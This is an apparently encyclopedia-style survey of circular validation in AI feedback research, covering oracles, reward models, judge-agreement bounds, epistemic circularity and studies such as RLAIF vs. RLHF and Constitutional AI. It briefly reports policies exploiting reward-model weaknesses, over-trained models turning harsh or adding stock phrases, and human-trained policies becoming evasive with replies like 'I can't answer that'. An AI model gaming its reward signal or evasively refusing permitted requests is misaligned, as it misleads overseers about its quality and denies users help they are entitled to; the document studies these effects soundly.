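# Circular validation in AI feedback research when the labels come from an oracle

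## AI feedback, oracles and circular validation

AI feedback is feedback that one machine-learning model gives on another's output, in place of a human rater. It can be a label, a score, a written critique or a short program that computes a reward. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits this training method with the success of ChatGPT. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers have asked whether a model could do their work, and several papers report that it can.

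Much of the evidence comes from tasks where a program can already supply the right answer, such as a simulated robot whose progress the simulator measures, or a mathematics problem with an answer key. Experiments on these tasks are inexpensive and exact, but the tasks never needed a human rater, so a good result on them can mean less than it seems to. In the worst case, the validation is circular because what is being tested and the standard it is tested against share a source, which partly guarantees the result. More often, the test is sound but the claim based on it is too broad. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how feedback turns into behaviour.

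### From preference labels to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Asked whether it knows who the South African president is, one model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

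A *reward model* turns the comparisons into numbers. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. To build the reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is close to zero when the chosen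 response scores much higher and large when the model scores the rejected response higher. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a single reward, such as 4.2, has no meaning on its own.

The model that developers want to improve, the *policy*, now writes responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the people whose choices it summarises, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without improving. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between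 two probability distributions. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but cannot show whether the reward was faulty.

The mathematics is the same whether a person or a model makes the choices. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model picks the better response in each pair, and developers fit the reward model to those choices as before. A model can also score each response directly during training, or grade the finished policy. In any of these roles it is a *judge*, whether developers prompted a general-purpose model (LLM-as-a-judge) or trained one for the purpose. A reward model fitted to a judge's labels will also learn the judge's systematic mistakes, because the fitting procedure treats mistaken labels the same way as correct ones.

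### The oracle, the target and four points of entry

An *oracle* is a source of labels that an experiment treats as correct by definition. It is usually a program, such as a simulator's reward function, a unit test or an answer key. The term appears early in this literature, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on standard reinforcement learning tasks while hiding the true reward from them. Contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour per task. The average comparison took them three to five seconds, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with a "synthetic oracle", a program that immediately chose the clip that had earned more reward.

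That oracle makes no mistakes about the task's reward. Yet on some tasks, the agents that learned from people did better than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers suggest this may be because human comparisons amount to a better-shaped reward, one that gives more guidance on the way to the goal. An oracle's answers can thus differ from a person's even when the person answers carefully.

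The difference matters because of the *target*, meaning whatever a claim is about. If a paper presents its judge as a replacement for human raters, the target is what suitably informed people would judge, and the oracle's labels at most measure that. The measurement is excellent in some domains but misses a good deal in others. For example, a program can pass every unit test and still be unreadable, and a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Lambert notes the problem of bad reasoning in reward models trained to predict whether an answer is correct, since their labels depend only on the final answer.

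An oracle can enter a study through the training labels, selection, scoring or the choice of tasks. Training labels are the most obvious route. Lambert describes reward models trained on pairs of responses to the same problem, with the correct one labelled "chosen" and the incorrect one "rejected". The loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and the files look like any other preference data, but the labels come entirely from an answer key rather than from anyone's preferences.

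Using an oracle for selection is easier to overlook. Researchers who never train on oracle labels may still use oracle scores to decide which prompt, checkpoint or reward function to keep. In Eureka, for example, a language model writes reward code for robots, and the best versions are selected using the task's own success measure. A paper can then truthfully state that the feedback came from a model, even though the oracle was used to choose among dozens of versions of that feedback. How much this matters depends on how many candidates there were and how widely they varied.

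In scoring, the oracle produces the numbers in the results table, and this is often its proper use. If training and selection did not use the oracle, its score is an outside check on the method, at least for what the oracle measures.

Researchers who want an exact result choose tasks that have a checker, so every item in the study is one that a program can settle. This choice comes before everything discussed above and can't be seen in the data. However the data are split into training and test sets, both sets have the same restriction. It may not matter for a claim about mathematics problems with numerical answers, but it is the main concern for a claim about advice, essays or research ideas.

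### What a good score against an oracle can support

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a clear example of a test in which the learner and the labels share a source. The study compares mathematical accounts of how people choose between two stretches of an agent's behaviour. Before turning to human data, the researchers take a known reward function, use one of these accounts to generate artificial preferences from it, and then try to recover the reward function with a learner that assumes the same account. The learner has no access to the reward function and could still do badly, for instance with too few comparisons. But it cannot be wrong about how the labels arose, because they were generated by the account it assumes.

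The researchers are open about this, and say they are asking at that point how each account performs when it correctly describes the data. This is a sensible check on an algorithm, since a learner that failed it would hardly be worth trying on people. But passing it would be no evidence that people choose in the assumed way. A shared source makes a test circular only for the assumption built into that source.

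By contrast, a team avoids circular validation if it trains a judge on oracle labels for one set of problems, freezes the judge, and measures its accuracy on new problems that played no part in training or selection. Critics sometimes call this circular too, because the oracle supplies both sets of labels, but the judge can still fail on the new problems. A high score is evidence that the judge predicts the oracle's labels on problems of that kind. This is useful when the oracle is slow, expensive or unavailable at the moment of use, because the judge can rank a hundred candidate solutions before anyone runs the full set of tests.

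Showing that a judge predicts the oracle does not show that it can replace people. The oracle may disagree with people on the tasks in the study, and the judge may behave quite differently on tasks that have no oracle. For example, a judge could have learned to spot arithmetic slips, which helps little when it compares two condolence letters. Someone who concludes without further evidence that the judge can replace people is making an untested transfer claim, which may well be true, rather than arguing in a circle. The distinction matters because circularity can be fixed with a cleaner experiment on the same tasks, whereas a transfer claim needs an experiment on different ones.

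Medical researchers face a closely related problem when they grade diagnostic software. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root tip of a tooth, separates three properties of the reference labels: whether the labeller avoided looking at the image that the software sees, how accurate the labels are, and whether the thing labelled is the disease that the software supposedly detects. A reference can be strong on one property and weaker on another. For example, a specialist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray gives an independent reference, but such scans catch only about 90% of the cases that tissue examination reveals.

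According to the review, a reference that fails the test of independence can still be adequate for some claims. If experts mark dark areas on an X-ray, and software finds the same areas on the same X-ray, the experts' marks are an adequate standard for the claim that software and experts agree about the image. It is a mistake to report that agreement as detection of the disease. Whether the labels in an oracle study are adequate likewise depends on what the study claims.

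### How far agreement carries

Suppose a judge agrees with an oracle on 95% of items, each with a yes-or-no label, and the oracle agrees with people on 80% of the same items. The judge then agrees with people on between 75% and 85% of the items, so the rate can't be 95%. Multiplying the two figures to get 76% is also wrong, because it leaves out items where the judge and people both disagree with the oracle and therefore agree with each other.

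Suppose there are 100 items with two possible answers each, and the judge disagrees with the oracle on 5 while the oracle disagrees with people on 20. If the 5 all fall outside the 20, the judge disagrees with people on 25 items and agrees on 75. If the 5 all fall inside the 20, the judge agrees with people on those 5, because the only alternative to the oracle's answer is the one people gave. It then disagrees with people on 15 items and agrees on 85. The judge's agreement with people is therefore between 75% and 85%, and the two original percentages cannot narrow that range.

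The general rule takes a few lines. Write a for the agreement between judge and oracle, b for the agreement between oracle and people, and x for the share of items on which the judge departs from the oracle *and* the oracle departs from people. The judge matches people in two cases: when both agreements hold, which happens on a share a + b − 1 + x of the items, and when both fail, which happens on a share x. Added together these give

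agreement between judge and people = a + b − 1 + 2x.

The overlap x cannot exceed the smaller of 1 − a and 1 − b. It also cannot fall below zero or below 1 − a − b, which is the minimum overlap when the two sets of failures add up to more than the total number of items. The agreement must therefore lie between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. If the judge's departures from the oracle are statistically independent of the oracle's departures from people, then x = (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.01 in the example, and the agreement is 77%. Multiplying a by b gives only 76% because it leaves out the items on which the two errors cancel.

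There is usually no reason to assume that the judge's disagreements with the oracle are independent of the oracle's disagreements with people. The judge may disagree with the oracle only where the oracle is wrong, and so agree with people on near 85% of items, or it may disagree on hard items that the oracle and people both get right, which brings the figure near 75%. A perfect copy of this oracle would agree with people on exactly 80% of items, so a judge that started at 85% would agree with people less often as its score against the oracle rose from 95% to 100%.

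The judge disagrees with the oracle on only 5 items, so it must repeat at least 15 of the 20 oracle labels that people consider mistaken. A judge can agree closely with a fallible oracle only if it shares most of the oracle's errors. Medical statisticians know this effect well. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of patients and the reference test detects half. If the two tests miss patients independently, comparing the new test with the reference gives its true sensitivity of 80%, but if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

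A poor reference can also make a test look worse than it is. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds that uncorrected figures understate accuracy when both the test and the reference rest on unreliable expert readings. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the test's errors are related to the reference's errors. Statistical methods can correct for a judge's errors, but they need some information about that relation, typically from a modest number of independent human labels.

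The calculation has several limits. It assumes that people have one answer per item, such as a majority vote, although Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. With more than two possible labels, two errors need not cancel, so the lower bound becomes a + b − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Most importantly, a and b must come from the same items, so a judge's 95% on mathematics cannot be combined with an oracle's 80% on programming. On an open-ended task, such as judging which of two essays argues better, there is no oracle label, so a and b do not exist and the bounds cannot be used to predict how well the judge will do.

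### Epistemic circularity and the fuel gauge

This fault is a case of what philosophers call *epistemic circularity*, in which an argument defends the reliability of a source of belief using premises that come from that same source. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, takes sense perception as the example. Suppose someone lists many perceptual beliefs, notes whether each was true, finds that 97% were, and concludes that perception is reliable. If one of the beliefs was that a goldfinch sat outside the kitchen window, the person knows it was true only by having looked. A photograph would not remove the circularity, because someone would still have to look at it.

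Anyone who accepts the list of premises already relies on perception in practice, and would have to appeal to its reliability if a critic pressed hard enough. This differs from the textbook fallacy in which the conclusion is one of the premises, because "Perception is reliable" is not on the list.

Alston holds that the track record can support its conclusion if a person can have justified perceptual beliefs without first having justified a general claim about perception. But it cannot persuade someone who truly doubts perception, because that person will also doubt the entries in the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later concession by Alston that crystal-ball gazers could defend their own practice in the same way, so the defence does not help distinguish good sources from bad.

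Jonathan Vogel made the problem vivid with a case he published in 2000. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe it is reliable and no other information about the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes that the tank is full, combines this belief with the reading, and notes that the gauge was correct. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days the gauge has a flawless record in her notes, and she concludes that it is reliable.

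Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because every step Roxanne takes seems justified under that theory. Nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about her gauge, but they disagree about why. Barnett places the error on the first day, because she was not justified in trusting an unverified gauge about the fuel, let alone about its own reliability. Others accept her daily belief about the tank and reject only the inference to reliability. That position is hard to defend, since someone who justifiably believes both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full can hardly refuse to believe that the two match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no completely satisfactory solution exists.

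The most useful diagnosis for designing experiments comes from Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, which calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She knows beforehand that no reading will count against the gauge. An inquiry that could not have undermined a claim should not count as support for it. In oracle studies, a held-out test can undermine the claim that a judge predicts the oracle. But no number of oracle-scored trials can undermine the claim that the oracle's labels are the ones people would give, because the trials contain no information about people.

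Philosophers find perception a hard case because they can find no way to check it from outside. A driver, however, can check a fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. AI judges are mostly like fuel gauges, because researchers can check them by asking people, at some expense. The philosophical problem with perception is therefore no excuse for skipping that check.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

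Neuroscience has already publicly confronted a related error. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) described "double dipping", the use of the same data first to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. This is an easy mistake to make with brain scans, because a scanner records activity at about 100,000 small locations (voxels) and researchers have to concentrate on some of them. If they keep the voxels that respond most strongly in the experiment and then use the same recordings to show that these voxels respond strongly, part of the effect is noise that happened to raise those voxels' readings.

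One demonstration used brain recordings from people who looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two tasks. The researchers selected voxels using all the data before dividing it into training and test halves, so the test data influenced the selection. A simple classifier identified both the type of object and the viewer's task with more than 90% accuracy (chance was 50%), but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels using data independent of the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object dropped to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The original task result was therefore an artefact and the object result was real but exaggerated, a difference that the original figures did not reveal.

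Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis with this error, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, and some of the claims did not depend on the distorted analysis. The problem has persisted. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that circularity affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade, using a broader definition that includes presenting existing knowledge as new discovery.

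The main remedy is to select with one set of data and test with another, unless one can show that the selection could not have influenced the result. Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, adds that independent data are necessary but not sufficient. Researchers must also fix the selection rule before they see the results, preferably in a public registration, because otherwise they could try several apparently independent rules and keep the one that gives the most interesting answer. For AI feedback, the equivalent would be to fix the judge's prompt, the checkpoint and the scoring rule before anyone opens the test set.

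Testing on fresh problems labeled by the same oracle guards against chance patterns in a particular sample. A study that leaves those problems untouched until the end avoids double dipping. But if the oracle measures the wrong thing, its error recurs in every new batch of labels. To find that error, researchers need labels from another source, which for most claims about replacing human raters means asking human raters.

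## RLAIF compared with RLHF, with human raters as the check

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI feedback can replace human feedback. They trained some language models on people's preferences and others on a model's preferences, then asked people which responses were better. The tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, to give helpful replies in a conversation, and to reply harmlessly to provocative questions. These tasks have no answer key, so a program could not supply the labels the way it does for judges trained on checkable answers.

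### From a prompt to a trained policy

The labeller was PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google language model. Its prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with two candidate responses, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word, rather than a written verdict, and rescaled them to add up to one. A result such as 0.6 and 0.4 is a *soft label*, which records which response scored higher and by how much.

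The order of the two responses affected which one the model chose. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 L picked the same position in 18% of summary pairs, and the smallest version, PaLM 2 XS, did so in 56%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. With some prompts, the model first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers then included in a second prompt to get its choice.

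A copy of PaLM 2 XS became the reward model. If the labeller gives the first response a probability q, and the reward model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, the loss on that pair is

−q log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − q) log σ(r₂ − r₁).

This is smallest when σ(r₁ − r₂) equals q, so a soft label of 0.6 trains the reward model to score the first response about 0.4 points higher. A hard label, with q equal to 1, would keep pushing the scores apart. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the policy, another PaLM 2 XS, to write responses that the reward model scored highly. For comparison, they trained a second reward model and policy on the human labels that came with the datasets.

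### Agreement with people and preference by people

*Labeller alignment* is the share of pairs on which the labeller and a human annotator pick the same response:

alignment = (1/D) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ].

D is the number of pairs, Pᵢⱼ is the probability the labeller gives to response j in pair i, and hᵢ is the annotator's choice. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The labeller's confidence doesn't affect the score, so a correct choice at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

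The researchers tested the finished policies on inputs kept out of training. Raters ranked responses from several policies, without ties. Three people rated each item, which gave about 18,000 ratings. Their agreement was 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. In harmless dialogue, many responses were equally safe, so raters marked each one as harmless or harmful instead. The baseline in the table is a model of the same size with no preference training.

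| Measure | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller alignment, best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Human-trained policy preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% | – |
| AI-trained policy preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% | – |
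| AI-trained policy preferred to human-trained policy | 50% | 52% | – |
| Responses rated harmless: baseline, human-trained, AI-trained | – | – | 64%, 76%, 88% |

Human raters showed no significant preference between the AI-trained and human-trained policies on summaries and helpfulness. They rated the AI-trained policy's replies harmless significantly more often. A non-significant difference does not prove equality, but head-to-head rates of 50% and 52% make a large gap unlikely.

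Alignment tests the AI labeller on existing responses, while win rates test the responses that the trained policy writes, so either can be good when the other is poor. When PaLM 2 XS replaced a larger labeller, alignment on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the larger labeller.

One likely reason is that random errors cancel. Suppose a share p of people prefer response A, and a labeller copies a random person's choice but flips it with probability ε. The labeller then picks A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when p is. With enough pairs, a reward model can therefore recover the right order from labels that are individually unreliable. Systematic errors, such as a bias towards longer responses, do not cancel.

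The reward model's accuracy was an even weaker guide to which policy human raters would prefer. Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies that differed only in the prompt given to the AI labeller. Their reward models matched human choices on 77.9% and 74.2% of held-out pairs, but raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one 59% of the time.

A judge can also do well on test questions and still produce a flawed policy, because reinforcement learning searches for any responses that score highly, including kinds the test questions never covered. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a case. The AI labels were reasonably well calibrated on the researchers' own test questions, but policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most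 of their replies to hostile prompts.

### Human data behind the AI labels

Lee and colleagues describe RLAIF as an alternative that "does not depend on human annotation". This is true of the preference labels that trained the AI reward model, but PaLM 2, which produced those labels, had already learned from text that people wrote and from examples of instructions with suitable answers. Much of its skill as a labeller therefore came from earlier human work. The test is still not circular, because the human raters could have disliked the result.

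The researchers also used human labels to choose the prompt. They tried eleven prompts on summaries and ten on each kind of dialogue, measured each against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs, and used the best. Human labels therefore served as the oracle in oracle selection. The best prompt beat the plainest by one to three percentage points, depending on the task, so the alignment figures are at most slightly inflated. But the choice of prompt mattered, because a change of this kind produced the 59% preference between the two summary policies. The win rates remain a fair test because the inputs were new. A team with no human labels would have had to guess which prompt to use.

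A language model also helped select the policies trained on human labels. For every policy, the researchers picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare the checkpoints' responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves before choosing a checkpoint. The final comparison is therefore between human and AI training labels, with AI helping to select the policies on both sides.

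Raters and labellers can also share a bias towards surface features such as length. Summaries from the AI-trained and human-trained policies averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted raters' choices from the ratio of the two responses' lengths, then used its prediction for responses of equal length. The AI-trained policy's win rate over the baseline fell from 71% to 59%, and the human-trained policy's from 73% to 61%, so the adjustment removed more than half of each policy's lead over an even split. The two policies stayed close to each other, at 47% to 53%, and the helpfulness results hardly changed.

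On a fourth dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after this correction, and the researchers left the dataset out of the main comparison. The correction covers only length, so if raters and labeller both give too much credit to a confident tone, for instance, the error will not show up in the win rates. To find it, researchers would need raters with the time or expertise to check what the responses say.

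### Constitutional AI's divided labels

In the earlier Anthropic project, people supplied the labels for helpfulness and a model supplied those for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues began with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful. They prompted it to answer provocative requests, criticize each answer using a written principle, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers.

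For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers gave a separate model a conversation, two responses and one of 16 principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. They used its probabilities for "A" and "B" as soft labels. They then trained a single reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They therefore claim only that the method used no human labels that identify harmful outputs.

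Crowdworkers judged the models by holding conversations in which they chose between two models' responses at each turn. The researchers converted more than 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, on which a 100-point lead usually means winning about 64% of comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI labels for harmlessness scored as less harmful than those trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

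However, the human labels came from an earlier project whose instructions did not discourage evasive answers, so workers often rewarded replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, the researchers hired raters through a different company and told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues suspect that the old labels made the human-trained policy evasive and so lowered its score. The experiment therefore compared AI feedback written for the new goal with human feedback collected for an old one. To separate the effect of the labeller from that of the instructions, the team would have needed new human labels collected under the new instructions.

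The handicap also points to a practical advantage of AI feedback, since rewriting a principle takes minutes, far less time than collecting 100,000 new human comparisons. Lee and colleagues took their human harmlessness labels from the same earlier project, so their result of 88% against 76% partly reflects that dataset.

### Human reference labels in 2025 and 2026

The models in both studies are now several generations old. For newer models, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) asked when a model can replace one human annotator without much reducing the panel's agreement. The researchers took three human annotations per item, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, replaced one annotation at random with the model's, and measured again. A model passes if they can be statistically confident that disagreement grows by no more than 10%. For example, if human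 agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.56.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers picked each model's best prompt for each dataset, the count rose to 95, partly because they picked the prompts using the same human labels they used to judge whether a model passed. When they used a majority vote over three prompts for every model, the count was 83.

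The outcome depended heavily on the task. On judgments of persuasiveness, agreement among people was 0.31, and it fell to 0.18 or less with any of the models on the panel. Subjectivity cannot fully explain this, because all the models also failed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement was 0.90 among people and 0.61 in the best mixed panel. On a set of comparisons between chatbot responses, the kind of label RLAIF replaces, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. On most of the other preference datasets, agreement among people was so low (below 0.2) that a pass is weak evidence about the model.

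*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reads the wider literature more favourably and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed the agreement between human annotators in subjective domains. Lee and colleagues similarly compared their labeller's 78% on summaries with an estimated 73–77% agreement among people, but they had kept only pairs on which the annotator was highly confident.

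However, agreement between two people is a low standard for a judge. Suppose that on every pair 85% of people prefer the same response. Two random people then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, while a judge that always chose the majority's response would match a random person 85% of the time. A judge at 78% would beat a single annotator but still differ from the majority on 10% of pairs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds this effect of individual variation in real data, where models generally agree better with the majority vote of several people than with individuals.

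Language-model judges have had particular trouble with creative work. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 prompted models matched human preferences between pieces of writing only 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best reached 68.7% on English pairs, but a reward model trained for the task reached 81.8%, so the preferences were predictable. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that models' rankings of marketing ideas typically correlated with human panels' rankings at 0.35 or less. By contrast, *LitBench* (2025) reports that the strongest general-purpose judges came close to specially trained ones on short stories. However, its reference labels are Reddit upvotes, which also reflect what readers happened to see.

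*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tested whether a model could replace human raters of property advertisements. About 100 people each compared ten pairs of descriptions of homes in Chicago. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then received some of a participant's choices, along with the participant's reasons, and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, which Yang considers too low to replace human evaluation. Some errors came from favouring the longer description and others from preferences the participant had never stated, but more than half had no clear pattern. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the model without knowing how well another person could predict the same participant's choices.

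That accuracy is close to the 62.7% that PaLM 2 XS reached when labelling summaries, and people preferred the policy trained on those labels to the baseline. The same accuracy can be adequate for training a policy but poor for forecasting one buyer's choice, because a weak judge's random errors can average out over thousands of training pairs but not in a single forecast.

Newer comparisons of training data rely more on models for the final score than Lee and colleagues did. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on equal dollar amounts of human and synthetic preference data, at an estimated $1.30 per human example and one or two cents per synthetic one. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, for two of the three models, and never overtook it on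 summaries.

A language model decided those wins. Two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task, and on summaries they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. With 50 items, the margin of error on that figure is about 14 points either way, so the check could easily miss a moderate bias towards policies trained on synthetic data. The synthetic data included model-written conversations as well as model-written labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

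In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models preferred the trained policy to its starting point by majority vote in 63.3% of comparisons, and people did so in 50.7%. Excluding ties, the shares were 83% for the models and 85% for people. In this small test with non-expert raters, models and people agreed on which policy was better overall, but the models gave fewer ties.

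Human labels can be unreliable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that a model can, under some conditions, estimate a group's average opinion better than individual annotators can, even those who belong to the group. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a small human-labelled set with a larger AI-labelled one. Comparisons between AI and human labels depend on how consistent the human labels are, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers do not report agreement between annotators in their methods sections.

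## Simulated teachers in place of people

The comparisons of human and AI feedback relied on thousands of human ratings. Researchers developing new ways to learn from feedback often use a simulated teacher instead, because they need labels faster and more cheaply than people can provide them. In robotics, this teacher is usually a short program with access to the task's true reward. In language-model research, it is usually a large model whose judgments the experiment treats as correct. In both cases the teacher is an oracle, and how well the results apply to people depends on how closely people resemble it.

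### The scripted teacher

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated walking robot learns from comparisons between *segments*, which are short stretches of its behaviour. A *scripted teacher*, like the synthetic oracle in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, adds up the hidden true reward over each segment and picks the larger total:

prefer A to B if Σₜ r(Aₜ) > Σₜ r(Bₜ),

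where r(Aₜ) is the reward at step t of segment A.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around teachers of this kind. They considered real human input ideal but too slow for testing every candidate algorithm, and they considered a teacher who never errs unrealistic. They therefore added several imperfections, starting from the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[Σₜ γ^(H−t) r(Aₜ) − Σₜ γ^(H−t) r(Bₜ)]).

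Here H is the number of steps in a segment, and β sets how consistent the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows its choices approach those of the scripted rule. A γ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight, so the teacher resembles a viewer who mostly remembers the end of a clip.

Suppose a robot strides well and then stops in segment A, earning rewards of 6, 0 and 0. In segment B it stumbles and then recovers, earning 0, 0 and 5. The teachers respond as follows.

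| Teacher | Behaviour | Response to A (total 6) and B (total 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the larger total | Always A |
| Stochastic | Chooses by the formula, with β = 1 | A 73% of the time |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | A 90% of the time |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close | A tie, if the threshold is above 1 |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both totals are low | No label, if the threshold is above 6 |
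| Myopic | Gives earlier steps less weight, with γ = 0.9 | Always B, since 6 × 0.9² is only 4.86 |

The researchers tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the task with a four-legged robot, however, teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs gave better results than the oracle, which always had to choose.

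The learner in these experiments models the probability of choosing A as σ(Σₜ r̂(Aₜ) − Σₜ r̂(Bₜ)), where r̂ is the reward function being learned. This is the stochastic teacher's formula with β = γ = 1, so the learner has the same advantage as in the earlier test with artificial preferences. The oracle is the limiting case as β grows, and the true reward function explains every label it gives that isn't a tie.

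Human choices, unlike the scripted teacher's, may not fit any set of step-by-step rewards. Someone might reject a segment because of one bad moment, or prefer one because of where the robot is heading. The final score also favours the scripted teacher, because *B-Pref* measures success by the true reward that generated the labels.

Adding imperfections to the teacher reduces this advantage only if people err in similar ways. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed around the mistake teacher. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize errors, so the method treats a label as suspect if the partly trained reward model gives it a low probability. It leaves moderately unlikely labels out of training and reverses the most unlikely ones. This makes sense for random mistakes, but a person who consistently cares about something the reward model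 has not yet learned will also give labels with low predicted probability, and the method could reverse those too.

Cheng and colleagues report that their method suits non-experts better than earlier methods do. But *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a leading noise filter on simulated teachers whose errors depended on features of the behaviour, and found that such errors can be harder to detect than uniform ones. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses all five of the older imperfections, adapted to a setting in which users rate one segment at a time. Other researchers, however, now use vision-language models as teachers.

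### Human and scripted labels compared

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained simulated robots on both human and scripted labels. The researchers provided the human labels themselves, comparing between 100 and 1,000 pairs of segments per task. They tested three reward models. The standard one bases each step's reward on that step alone, and the second can also use earlier steps. The third, their own, uses earlier steps too and gives some moments more weight than others.

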